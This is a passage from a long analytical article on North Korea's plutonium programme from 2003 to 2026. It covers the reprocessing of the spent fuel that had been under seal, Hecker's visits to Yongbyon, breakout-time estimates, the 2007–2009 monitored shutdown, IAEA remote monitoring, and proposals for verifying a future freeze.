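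The three-month period that began with North Korea's January announcement ended the day after the Council met. Du Preez and Potter wrote that most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect then. But according to the IAEA's fact sheet, neither the treaty's members, nor its three depositary governments, nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea had left the treaty.

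## 2003 to 2006: what became of the spent fuel

By the time the Security Council met on 9 April 2003, North Korea had restarted its small reactor and had probably begun moving the canned fuel out of the pond. By its own account, it finished extracting the plutonium from all 8,000 rods that June. Satellite photographs were enough to confirm the restart, but the reprocessing was much harder to confirm, and American officials doubted the claim for most of a year.

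### The reactor restarts

On his flight home on 26 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, praised North Korea's "wise choice" to keep the 5 MWe reactor idle. Shortly after he left, a plume reportedly rose over the reactor. His department confirmed the restart the next day, 67 days after North Korea had cut the first seals there, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003). The Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) shows steam rising from the cooling tower. Braun and colleagues date the restart to January, when they say the operators loaded the fuel.

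The speed of the restart surprised many analysts, but North Korea had kept the reactor in working order. Ri Hong Sop, the director of the Yongbyon site, told the Stanford visitors that maintenance had continued throughout the freeze. The operators also had a full core of rods made before 1994, and they corrected a fault from the 1980s, when an uneven flow of neutrons had overheated the lower part of the core and ruptured many rods. Ri said only one rod ruptured in the first year after the restart.

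### Trucks, steam and krypton

In January 2003 American satellites photographed trucks pulling up to the building housing the spent fuel pond. *Satellites Said to See Activity at North Korean Nuclear Site* (Sanger and Schmitt, 2003) reported that the satellites could not see the cargo. Analysts thought that workers were probably taking the fuel rods away, either to hide them or to reprocess them, and that North Korea could start producing bomb-grade plutonium by the end of March.

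The Radiochemical Laboratory runs on steam piped from a coal-fired plant. Commercial images from 15 and 28 January showed smoke at the plant and steam leaking from the pipes. According to GlobalSecurity.org's *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon)*, images from a week later suggested that the plant had stopped, perhaps because North Korea had only been testing it. The Institute for Science and International Security saw no obvious activity at the laboratory in March.

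Krypton-85 can provide more direct evidence of reprocessing. Fission produces this gas, and most of it stays in the fuel until the rods are dissolved. It then escapes through the reprocessing plant's stack because it is hard to trap. Carnegie Endowment (2003) noted that the United States was thought to have detectors in South Korea, at sea and on aircraft. But the signal would have been weaker than from fresh fuel. Krypton-85 has a half-life of about 10.8 years, so fuel unloaded in 1994 had lost over 40 per cent of it by 2003, and the corroded rods may have leaked some of the rest.

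In July 2003 Japanese media quoted American sources as saying that krypton had been detected near Yongbyon, according to The Washington Times (2003). The New York Times reported that sensors on the border had detected raised krypton levels, and that the pattern pointed to a second, hidden site. A senior American official called this "worrisome, but still not conclusive", Dawn reported. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* explains why a hidden plant would be hard to confirm. Two or three stations downwind of Yongbyon would be enough to check that the known plant was shut, but the krypton already in the atmosphere quickly masks the output of a small plant at an unknown location.

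North Korea's statements were inconsistent. Its officials said in April 2003 that they had already reprocessed all 8,000 rods, a claim few believed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The Director of Central Intelligence's *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology* says instead that they signalled an intention to reprocess the fuel. South Korean media reported that North Korea told American officials in New York on 8 July that it had finished. North Korea said so publicly on 2 October. Powell replied that the United States had no evidence of this and had now heard the claim three times, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003).

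Other governments thought the work was on a smaller scale. In July South Korea said the North had reprocessed only "a small number" of rods (PBS NewsHour, *South Korea Accuses North of Working to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, 2003). Lumpkin's *North Korea halts plutonium reprocessing* (2003) reported in September that American officials believed work at the plant had stopped, though it had reportedly been active in August.

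North Korea later said that it had run a single continuous campaign from mid-January to the end of June. The steam images fit this poorly and would better fit a start in spring and a finish in late summer, though each satellite photograph shows only a moment and the plant may have been running between them. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) dates the separation to 2003 and 2004.

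### Hecker at the pond and the laboratory

On 8 January 2004 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly seven hours at Yongbyon. He was one of five Americans in an unofficial delegation led by John Lewis of Stanford. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004), Hecker told the US Senate that his hosts seemed worried that the United States did not believe they had reprocessed the fuel, and worried about what would happen if it did. Kim Gye Gwan, the vice foreign minister, asked whether Washington might use the findings as a pretext for an attack.

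At the pond, Hecker saw that the plates that had locked the canisters were gone. Many canisters were missing and many others stood open. The building was unheated and a thin sheet of ice covered the water. When he expressed concern about the canisters that were still closed, his hosts let him choose one at random and open it under water. It had held 20 rods but was empty.

One canister is a very small sample. If half of the closed canisters had still contained fuel, he would have had an even chance of picking an empty one. But North Korea would have been unlikely to let him choose if there were rods left to find. This, together with the open and missing canisters, convinced him that the fuel was no longer in the pond.

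Hecker could not establish where the spent fuel had gone. His hosts said that they had loaded the rods into metal baskets and shielded casks and trucked them to the Radiochemical Laboratory every day. They also said that about half of the American canisters had leaked, but that this had not caused major problems in removing the fuel. Hecker thought that storing 8,000 rods elsewhere would have been a serious health and safety hazard, but he could not rule out that the North Koreans had done so. When he asked to see the building where fuel enters the laboratory, they told him that nobody was working there and it was not available.

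At the laboratory he looked through shielded windows into the cells where North Korea said it had dissolved the fuel. The plant was in good repair, and its staff answered all his questions about the chemistry competently. They said they had worked in four six-hour shifts a day and could process 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate 50 tons would take 133 days, and the campaign they described lasted about 166, so the claim was possible on those figures. But the plant was idle and clean when he saw it, and he could not tell whether it had run in 2003.

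The staff added that they had mixed the new waste with the waste from their 1990 test. The proportions of isotopes in the old waste were part of the IAEA's evidence that North Korea had under-declared its plutonium. North Korea said the 1990 test had used only about 80 irradiated rods, so waste from 8,000 more would have greatly diluted the old waste. Hecker had no way to verify the mixing either.

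### The jar of metal

After the tour, the hosts brought a metal case into a conference room. It held a wooden box with two glass jars. They said that one jar contained 150 grams of plutonium oxalate, a powder produced in the process of making plutonium metal, and that the other contained 200 grams of the metal from the 2003 campaign. The metal was a thin-walled funnel about 1½ inches high, which they described as scrap from a casting.

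Hecker held the jar in a gloved hand. It was reasonably heavy and slightly warm, although everything else in the building was cold. Plutonium produces heat as it decays, roughly half a watt for a piece of this size. A radiation detector registered a count near the box. The powder and the metal were the right colours, and the metal had so little loose oxide that he thought it had not been in the jar for many weeks.

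The hosts gave the metal's density as 15 to 16 grams per cubic centimetre, as expected if they had alloyed it to make it easier to cast. The funnel's rough dimensions give a volume of about 14 cubic centimetres, so a weight of 200 grams would mean a density of about 14 grams per cubic centimetre. Lead's density is about 11 and uranium's about 19. The calculated density is reasonably close to the stated one, but the weight was also North Korea's figure.

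Hecker told the Senate that his observations were consistent with plutonium but that he could not definitively identify the material. Even a definitive identification would not have shown that the plutonium came from the fuel the IAEA had sealed. Director Ri Hong Sop pointed out to him that this would require measuring americium against plutonium-241, as the IAEA had done in 1992. Ri also declined to give the plutonium-240 content, saying that the IAEA knew it.

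Hecker's hosts asked whether he was now convinced that they had a nuclear "deterrent". He answered that a deterrent needs plutonium metal, a working bomb design and a way to deliver the bomb. He had seen evidence only of the ability to make the metal.

The Washington Post's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons* reported in 2004 that American analysts had studied plutonium by-products found on the visiting delegation's clothing. This was among the evidence for a new estimate of at least eight North Korean weapons, up from "possibly two". The newspaper called the estimates guesswork, based largely on circumstantial evidence, and said the State Department's intelligence bureau was the most sceptical.

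### A second core and a nuclear test

North Korea shut the reactor down around the end of March 2005, after about 26 months of operation, and announced on 11 May that it had removed all 8,000 rods. That was a short run for this reactor, but the fuel was at least ten years old when it was loaded and the operators did not trust its cladding. They loaded another core of old rods and restarted the reactor in mid-June. Satellite images showed that the reactor's plume was gone in April and back by September.

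Early estimates of the plutonium in this core were high. The Carnegie Endowment's *Estimates of North Korea's Possible Nuclear Stockpile* (2005) cites a range of 12 to 19 kilograms. At 6 kilograms a year, the reactor would have produced only 13 kilograms in 26 months of running. Later estimates are lower.

According to the director, the laboratory reprocessed this fuel between June and December 2005. By then, his staff had replaced some of the mixer-settlers with a more efficient type of separator, which raised the daily rate by 30 per cent. The IAEA had spent years negotiating to put sensors on the mixer-settlers. In August 2005 it told its members in *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement* (2005) that it had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since the end of 2002.

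The main estimates from 2006, in kilograms of separated plutonium, are:

| Estimate | From the sealed fuel | From the core unloaded in 2005 | Total, including any from before 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright and Brannan, June 2006 | 20–28 | 0–15 | 20–53 |
| Hecker, November 2006 | about 25 | 10–14 | 40–50 |

Albright and Brannan chose 20 kilograms as their lower limit for the sealed fuel because they were confident that North Korea had reprocessed at least most of the rods. They used zero for 2005 because there was no confirmation that the second campaign had finished. Hecker's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (2006) relies more on what the director had told him. Estimates of the number of weapons vary more than estimates of the amount of plutonium. Squassoni's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2006) gives six or eight weapons for the sealed fuel, which implies about 4 kilograms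 each, while Hecker gives four to six.

Hecker reports in *Technical Assessment of DPRK nuclear program and prospects* (2008) that North Korea later declared it had reprocessed 30 kilograms of plutonium in the two campaigns. If the 2005 core supplied 10 to 14 kilograms, the sealed fuel supplied only 16 to 20, which is 5 to 9 below Hecker's own estimate. The fuel may have produced less heat than analysts assumed, much of its plutonium may have gone into the waste, or North Korea may have left a bomb's worth out of its declaration. A plutonium measurement during the canning would have helped narrow down these explanations. None was made, and most of the 16 to 20 kilogram range falls within Albright's 1994 estimate of 25 kilograms, give or take 8.

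On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device underground. The United States confirmed the explosion from radioactive debris in air samples and put the yield at less than 1 kiloton, though North Korea had told China to expect about 4. Hecker thought the device most likely had a simple design and used about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The director told him that Yongbyon had made the plutonium metal and that it was the type he had held in the jar. Outsiders cannot determine which fuel supplied the plutonium, but by Hecker's figures more than half of the country's separated plutonium came from fuel that had been in the canisters under IAEA seal four years earlier.

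### How long the breakout took

Breakout time is how long a state needs to obtain material for a bomb once it abandons the limits on its programme. North Korea removed the last seal on 24 December 2002. The reprocessing dates below are based on what North Korea told Hecker.

| Event | Date | Days after the last seal |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing starts | mid-January 2003 | about 22 |
| First 8 kg of plutonium separated (calculated) | late February | about 60 |
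| Reactor's plume reported | 26 February | 64 |
| All 8,000 rods reprocessed | end of June | 188 |
| North Korea reportedly tells the United States | 8 July | 196 |

The breakout therefore took about six months for the whole stock and perhaps two for the first significant quantity, 8 kilograms of plutonium. The two-month figure assumes that the sealed fuel held 25 to 30 kilograms, in which case the plant would have needed five to six weeks to extract the first 8 kilograms. If reprocessing started in the spring, both figures would be a few months longer. The April 2003 claim would shorten the six months to about four, but North Korea's later account contradicts it.

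If the United States had shipped the canisters of spent fuel abroad before 2002, the breakout would have taken much longer. The restarted reactor would have needed 16 months to make 8 kilograms of plutonium. With two months for the fuel to cool, as in 2005, and four and a half to reprocess the core, North Korea would have had its first 8 kilograms around the end of 2004, two years after it cut the seals.

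The reprocessing plant was also ready to run, because North Korea had kept its mixer-settlers in working order during the freeze. The main addition was a line of glove boxes for turning plutonium into metal, which the staff said took three months to install. Hecker inferred that the staff had made plutonium metal before inspections began in 1992.

### What the freeze had let decay

The fuel fabrication plant had deteriorated much more than the reactor or the reprocessing plant. Parts of it had corroded so badly during the freeze that they collapsed. In August 2005 the director expected to make new fuel in 2006. By November 2006 he expected to make it in 2007 and to need another year to produce a full core. Until then the reactor depended on rods made before 1994, and too few remained for another full load. The operators had lowered the reactor's outlet temperature from 350°C to 300°C to protect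 the rods in it.

North Korea had done no maintenance on the 50 MWe reactor. When Hecker drove past in 2004, the concrete was cracked, the steel exhaust tower was heavily corroded and the building stood open to the weather. He saw no cranes or workers. In August 2005 the director said a design study had found that construction could continue on the site with much of the original equipment. Satellites photographed a mobile crane there that summer, but it was in the same place the following May.

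By November 2006 the work consisted of what the director called "partial preparation", such as removing rust from steel. He said the main difficulty was that factories in other industries would have to recover before they could supply the reactor. He had also said in 2005 that the reactor's core was already made and stored away from Yongbyon. If so, North Korea had enough graphite for the whole reactor, although in January 1997 it had shown the IAEA only about half a core.

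North Korea had not worked on the 200 MWe reactor at Taechon since 1994, and the director thought that starting again would probably cost less than finishing it. The country's annual plutonium production was therefore still limited to what the small reactor could make. After visiting in August 2007, the Stanford delegation concluded that probably neither of the larger reactors could be salvaged. In November 2010, its members saw workers tearing down the one at Yongbyon.

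## 2007 to 2026: a second monitored shutdown and the debate over how long freezes last

On 15 July 2007, nine months after its first nuclear test, North Korea stopped the 5 MWe reactor under a new agreement. Two days later the IAEA confirmed that all five facilities from the first freeze were shut. This second shutdown lasted 21 months.

### The shutdown of July 2007

The terms of the second shutdown came from the Six-Party Talks between the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and programmes. In February 2007 it agreed to "shut down and seal" Yongbyon as a first step and to let the IAEA return, and the other parties promised fuel oil and other aid.

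The inspectors needed new rules because nobody had settled whether North Korea still belonged to the NPT, and so whether its 1992 safeguards agreement still applied. The two sides wrote an ad hoc plan of eleven short paragraphs. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020) prints it in full. North Korea had to give inspectors access to all shut-down facilities and equipment, warn them before changing or moving anything, let them check each facility's design, and keep all records relevant to the monitoring. Access and records had been two of the longest disputes of the first freeze.

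The plan was also weaker because it covered only the facilities on a list that North Korea would supply and had no provision for measuring nuclear material. According to the IAEA, inspectors could watch the store of fresh fuel rods but not verify its contents. They also lost access to the research reactor and test assemblies, which they had inspected throughout the first freeze.

After four and a half years away, the inspectors could account for some materials better than others. Fuel rods are separate items that can be counted, and the operator's statement that two full cores had gone to the reactor since 2003 matched the agency's estimate of the remaining stock. But in a nearby building, a line that turned purified uranium into uranium dioxide was still running, and the inspectors could not estimate how much it had made since 2002. At the Radiochemical Laboratory, they found a new line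 for turning plutonium oxide into metal. North Korea said it did further work on the metal elsewhere in the country, at a place the plan did not cover.

In November 2007 North Korea also began to disable equipment, with American specialists on site. Workers cut steam lines at the reprocessing plant, removed furnaces and lathes from the fuel plant and started unloading the reactor. In June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower. American officials had wanted the damage to take about a year to undo.

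### September 2008 and April 2009

The talks then turned to how to verify North Korea's declarations, a question the Agreed Framework had postponed. Podvig (2020), in *Freeze and Verify*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that in 2008 North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records and declared 37 kilograms of plutonium. Hecker's figure of 30 kilograms covered only the plutonium North Korea had reprocessed, so the other 7 may have been in fuel still awaiting reprocessing. The declaration reportedly listed about 15 facilities, but apparently no enrichment plant. The United States wanted access to suspected undeclared sites, and the two governments made some progress on that but failed to agree on whether inspectors could take environmental samples there.

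North Korea suspended the disabling work in August 2008, complaining that the United States had not removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it had the inspectors take their seals and cameras off the reprocessing plant, barred them from the building and announced that it would bring in nuclear material within a week. The United States took North Korea off the list on 11 October, and within days the inspectors were back in the plant reapplying their seals. North Korea's removal of seals in 2002 had also been at least partly a bargaining move, but in 2008 it got what it asked for before reprocessing any fuel.

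The shutdown ended the following spring. North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. The next day North Korea told the inspectors to remove their equipment and leave, and they had left by 16 April. In 2002 ElBaradei had refused a similar request because the safeguards agreement was still in force, so North Korea cut the seals itself. In 2009 the inspectors removed the equipment. They were working under an ad hoc arrangement that North Korea had just ended, and they had no agreed treaty obligation to cite against the request.

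| | First freeze | Second shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | November 1994 | July 2007 |
| Inspectors leave | 31 December 2002 | 16 April 2009 |
| Length | about 97 months | 21 months |
| From North Korea's demand to the inspectors' departure | 19 days | 2 days |
| Who removed the seals | North Korea | the inspectors |
| Reprocessing begins, by North Korea's account | about 3 weeks after the last seal came off | within 9 days of the inspectors' departure |

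North Korea said it finished reprocessing the fuel by the end of August 2009, so the disabling work had done little to delay the reprocessing plant. The reactor took longer to restart, apparently more because North Korea chose to wait than because of the damage. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and the IAEA saw signs of operation that August. The reactor had a new cooling system that needed no tower.

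### What the IAEA can see from outside

Since its inspectors left in April 2009, the IAEA has relied on satellite images and on what North Korea publishes. It also keeps a team and equipment ready for a return and has built three-dimensional models of the facilities it used to inspect.

The small reactor is fairly easy to follow because it has to shed heat, so the IAEA looks for the discharge of cooling water. In March 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was probably in its seventh operating cycle (India Strategic, 2026).

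The IAEA judges what the Radiochemical Laboratory is doing partly by how long its steam plant runs. The reprocessing campaigns that North Korea announced in 2003, 2005 and 2009 each lasted four to five months, so when the steam plant ran for a similar time in 2016 and 2021, the agency judged this consistent with reprocessing a full core. A shorter run in spring 2018 pointed to waste treatment or maintenance. Grossi said that the laboratory also operated between January and September 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives 4 to 6 kilograms as a reasonable estimate of the plutonium from that campaign, but calls the amount uncertain. The steam plant's running time doesn't narrow the estimate, because the laboratory also needs steam to treat waste after the plutonium has been separated.

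Old inspection records are still useful for tracking North Korea's nuclear fuel. In 2009 inspectors saw too few fresh fuel rods to supply the three cores the reactor used between 2013 and 2022. North Korea must therefore have found or made more fuel, and the IAEA does not know where it came from.

Enrichment is much harder to measure from a distance. Work on a new building at Yongbyon began in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). Beyond Parallel (2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes Grossi telling the Board in June 2025 that the building had features similar to those of the Kangson plant. The agency firmly identified it as an enrichment plant only after Kim Jong Un toured a centrifuge hall in June 2026 and state media published photographs, which analysts compared with satellite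 images from the building's construction. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the agency concluded that the building's two floors could hold up to 28 centrifuge cascades.

The IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they work or how much of the time they run, according to Financial News (2026). If the cascades match the ones that Hecker's hosts described in 2010, with about 333 machines each and 4 SWU a year per machine, 28 of them would provide about 37,000 SWU a year, enough for roughly 190 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Output would fall to about 95 kilograms if only half the cascades were in use, and rise to about 390 if all of them were running and each machine had twice the capacity. An inspector could count the machines by walking through the building.

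The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a verification research group in London, that all the known plants have a combined enrichment capacity of about 90,900 SWU a year. VERTIC estimates this is enough to produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, or 13 significant quantities. The small reactor produces at most three-quarters of one significant quantity a year. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that North Korea put up another extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October 2026.

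Iran has gone through a similar loss of monitoring with much more sensitive material. In June 2022 it had the IAEA remove 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, but inspectors kept visiting its declared sites under its safeguards agreement. The IAEA lost this second layer of monitoring in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its field work in the country because of renewed fighting, and by June it had carried out only one inspection since, at the Bushehr power station. The IAEA (2026) has declared that it lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites, including of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If all of that is enriched to 60 per cent, the level Iran had reached before the strikes, it contains more than ten significant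 quantities, compared with three or four in the canisters at Yongbyon in 2002. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but not let anyone inspect it. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

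### How much plutonium the first freeze prevented

Defenders of the Agreed Framework, among them its American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. They often quote a figure of 100 weapons that the country could otherwise have had by 2003. The reactors' planned output allows a rough test of it. The number of weapons' worth of separated plutonium at the end of 2002 would be

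N = (1 − *l*) × [S + Σ P*f*(T − L)] / *m*

The sum runs over the reactors, and the assumptions are:

- S, the plutonium in the fuel unloaded in 1994, is 25 kilograms.
- P, each reactor's planned yearly output, is 6, 56 or 220 kilograms for the 5, 50 and 200 MWe reactors.
- *f* is the share of planned output that the reactor achieves.
- T is the number of years from start-up to the end of 2002. The small reactor restarts in January 1995. On the schedule that the US defence secretary gave Congress, the 50 MWe reactor would have run from about January 1996 and the 200 MWe reactor from about January 1997.
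- L is two years, because the most recent fuel would still have been in the reactor or cooling.
- *l*, the loss in reprocessing, is 10 per cent, and *m*, the plutonium in each weapon, is 5 kilograms.

| Case | Plutonium separated by the end of 2002 | Weapons' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only, at full output | 55 kg | 11 |
| Small reactor and the 50 MWe reactor, the latter two years late, both at 60% of planned output | 133 kg | 27 |
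| Small reactor and the 50 MWe reactor, on time and at full output | 307 kg | 61 |
| All three reactors, on time and at full output | 1,099 kg | 220 |

To build 100 weapons, North Korea would have needed 500 kilograms of separated plutonium, or about 556 kilograms before losses. The 1994 fuel and the two Yongbyon reactors would have supplied only 341 of that, even if all went to plan. The Taechon reactor would have had to produce the other 215, about one year of its planned output. Allowing for the two-year lag, it would have had to reach full power by about the beginning of 2000.

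That was three years behind North Korea's reported schedule, so the figure of 100 is conceivable, but it is hard to believe given how little graphite North Korea had shown the IAEA for either of the larger reactors. The reprocessing plant would also have had to handle roughly 400 extra tons of Taechon fuel. That would have taken its one finished line nearly two years, although the second line that inspectors found in 1994 might have done much of the work.

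It is generous to assume that the larger reactors would have reached their planned output. The core that North Korea reprocessed in 2025 had gone into service in the small reactor in July 2021. If it ran for three years at rated output, it would have made up to 18 kilograms of plutonium, three or four times the Institute's estimate for that campaign. The small reactor is now old, but its first years were also troubled, and the larger ones would have been new designs for North Korea.

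North Korea has also been free to finish the two larger reactors since 2002 but has not done so. The IAEA reported in 2022 that work had never resumed at either, and that North Korea had begun taking apart some of the buildings of the 50 MWe reactor. Critics of the freeze can take this as a sign that the reactors were never going to produce much. Defenders can reply that the freeze ruined the reactors by leaving them unmaintained for eight years, and what Hecker saw at the site supports this. Both could be true, because North Korea's economic collapse in the 1990s might have stopped the work even without the freeze.

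A range of roughly 10 to 60 weapons' worth is much easier to defend than 100. The lower end requires only the reactor that already worked and the fuel North Korea already had. North Korea actually entered 2003 with whatever plutonium it had separated before 1994, which the CIA thought was enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

### The critics' objections

Most critics accept that the Yongbyon facilities stood idle. Their main complaint, made by John Bolton and others in the Bush administration, is that North Korea pursued enrichment while it collected the fuel oil. Carlson, who is much more sympathetic to negotiation, agrees that the 1994 arrangements are not an adequate model, because they did not specifically address undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plants and then collapsed over that issue.

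Hecker has argued in reply that Washington should have confronted North Korea about enrichment without giving up the plutonium freeze. Estimates from 2002 support him. The CIA did not expect the enrichment plant to reach full output until the middle of the decade, while North Korea could extract several weapons' worth of plutonium from the fuel in the pond within months. Cutting off the oil did not stop the centrifuges, and it removed North Korea's stated reason for leaving the fuel alone.

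The critics' best answer is that the United States could not keep paying indefinitely for a freeze that covered plutonium but not enrichment. That argument looks stronger now, because enrichment has become by far the larger of North Korea's two routes to bomb material. But the main enrichment plants date from after the freeze, and so does most of the arsenal, which the Federation of American Scientists put at about 60 warheads in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. If the United States had kept the freeze going in 2002, it would have had several years to bargain over a small enrichment programme, though no one can know whether North Korea would have given it up.

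A second objection, which GAO raised in 1998, concerns the delay in verifying North Korea's 1992 declaration. American officials had accepted the delay to get a deal. It damaged the evidence, but the disputed plutonium matters much less today than it did when North Korea might have had no weapons. The delay did more lasting harm to confidence, because every later suspicion was easier to believe while the first declaration remained unverified.

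The hardest objection to answer is that the spent fuel stayed in North Korea. Shipping it abroad would have lengthened the breakout time from about two months to about two years. Defenders can reply that the fuel was North Korea's insurance against American default, and that it would not have given up the fuel before the key reactor components arrived. That is probably true for 1994, but it may have been possible to obtain the canisters later, for instance in exchange for some of the electricity that the delayed reactors were not providing.

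### Politics or monitoring

Others think the freeze collapsed because of worsening relations between North Korea and the United States, rather than the quality of the monitoring. Leon Sigal, a long-standing critic of American policy towards North Korea, titled a 2018 essay *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling*. On this view, North Korea accepted inspectors when relations were improving and expelled them when relations broke down, so better seals would have made no difference.

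The two shutdowns fit this well. In both cases, the equipment missed nothing at the monitored sites. The first shutdown ended five weeks after KEDO suspended the oil deliveries, and the second ended a day after the Security Council condemned the rocket launch. In October 2008, a political concession by Washington got inspectors' seals back on the reprocessing plant within days, after technical arguments had failed to do so.

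But the political disputes repeatedly concerned what the monitors could not see. The crisis of 2002 began with enrichment plants that nobody could inspect, and the crisis of 2008 began with samples from sites that North Korea had not declared. Podvig argues that persistent questions about hidden production undermine the political process. If so, a freeze with narrow coverage is likely to end in a political crisis, and it would be a mistake to count that crisis as a cause separate from the narrow coverage. The 2009 rocket launch is a better example of a purely political cause, since it had nothing to do with Yongbyon.

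Two cases are too few to establish how long a freeze typically lasts, but neither freeze lasted long after the benefits stopped. North Korea kept the 1994 freeze through years of late oil deliveries and delayed reactors, then cut the first seal 37 days after KEDO suspended the oil in 2002. It evidently tolerated delays better than outright cancellation.

### Proposals for a better freeze

The first proposals came soon after the freeze collapsed. In a 2003 paper for Sandia, Moon considered ways to refreeze Yongbyon quickly while talks continued, and added enrichment and weapons work to the list of things to verify. That would have dealt with the gap in coverage. A Carnegie Endowment and Nautilus Institute study published the same year covered verified disarmament, which would deal with the problem of restarts, since North Korea cannot reopen a plant it has taken apart. Wolfsthal wanted to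 send the spent fuel abroad, which would have removed the quickest source of plutonium.

Carlson suggested a freeze in three steps. North Korea would first stop reprocessing and enrichment at Yongbyon and quickly let inspectors in. Within about a year it would declare its other enrichment and reprocessing plants and freeze those too. Negotiations on how to investigate suspected undeclared plants would start immediately, but the arrangements could take effect later. He wanted the Security Council to give the deal legal force so that neither the inspectors' critics nor North Korea could dismiss it as informal. The deal would also explicitly require North Korea to preserve records. A joint commission of the parties could decide by a set majority how to resolve suspicions, as under the 2015 deal with Iran, whereas the IAEA had no such body to turn to in 2002.

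His second step is the difficult one, because North Korea has said that declaring its hidden plants would give the United States a list of targets. Carlson answers that a country that has really stopped production has no reason to keep the plants secret. His argument has become harder to make since June 2025, when the United States and Israel bombed enrichment plants that Iran had declared to the IAEA.

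Carlson would prefer North Korea to have no enrichment, even for power stations. He calculated that fuelling a single reactor of the size promised in 1994 would take about 120,000 SWU a year, enough for around 25 warheads if used for weapons instead. When he wrote, the known Yongbyon plant had an estimated capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. VERTIC's estimate for 2026 is already three-quarters of the 120,000 figure, although North Korea has no large power reactor to fuel.

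Podvig tried to avoid the target-list problem with a scheme he calls deferred verification. North Korea would stop everything from uranium mining to reprocessing and declare all its production sites, but it would not have to reveal where it keeps its weapons. It would declare how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it had ever made, and how much of that it had given to the military. Inspectors would check the production totals against the records and leftover material at the production sites. They would verify the military share only when North Korea dismantled its weapons and handed over the material.

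The method would look for hidden plants by checking whether uranium is missing from the accounts. A plant with the capacity VERTIC estimates for the whole country would use about 80 tons of natural uranium a year, which would be hard to hide in the records of a country that claimed to have stopped mining. One bomb requires only about 6 tons, which could easily fall within the errors in decades of mining records. Podvig accepts this. He argues that for a state that already has an arsenal, a violation matters when it adds substantially to the total, so inspectors need to find large plants rather than account for every kilogram.

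That standard is sensible for a country with dozens of warheads, but it relies heavily on the records. During the first freeze North Korea refused to let the IAEA seal its operating records, so nobody can rule out that it altered them before handing over the 18,000 pages in 2008. Podvig expects some records to be missing and confidence in the first declaration to be low. He also wants a procedure for visiting suspected sites, and suggests that inspectors could confirm by looking that a building has no centrifuges, without taking the samples over which the 2008 talks broke down. A visit of that kind worked at Kumchang-ri, but it would work less well if North Korea had time to clear out a small centrifuge hall beforehand.

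His scheme would leave North Korea with its weapons for years, which Washington has never formally accepted, but it would stop the arsenal from growing. It would also end the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of some weapons and decays by half about every 12 years.

North Korea has recently shown no interest in another monitored freeze. In September 2025 its mission in Vienna said the IAEA had "no legal right" to interfere in the affairs of a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. AFP reported that Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, has since called the country's nuclear status "absolute" and dismissed talk of denuclearisation as silly.
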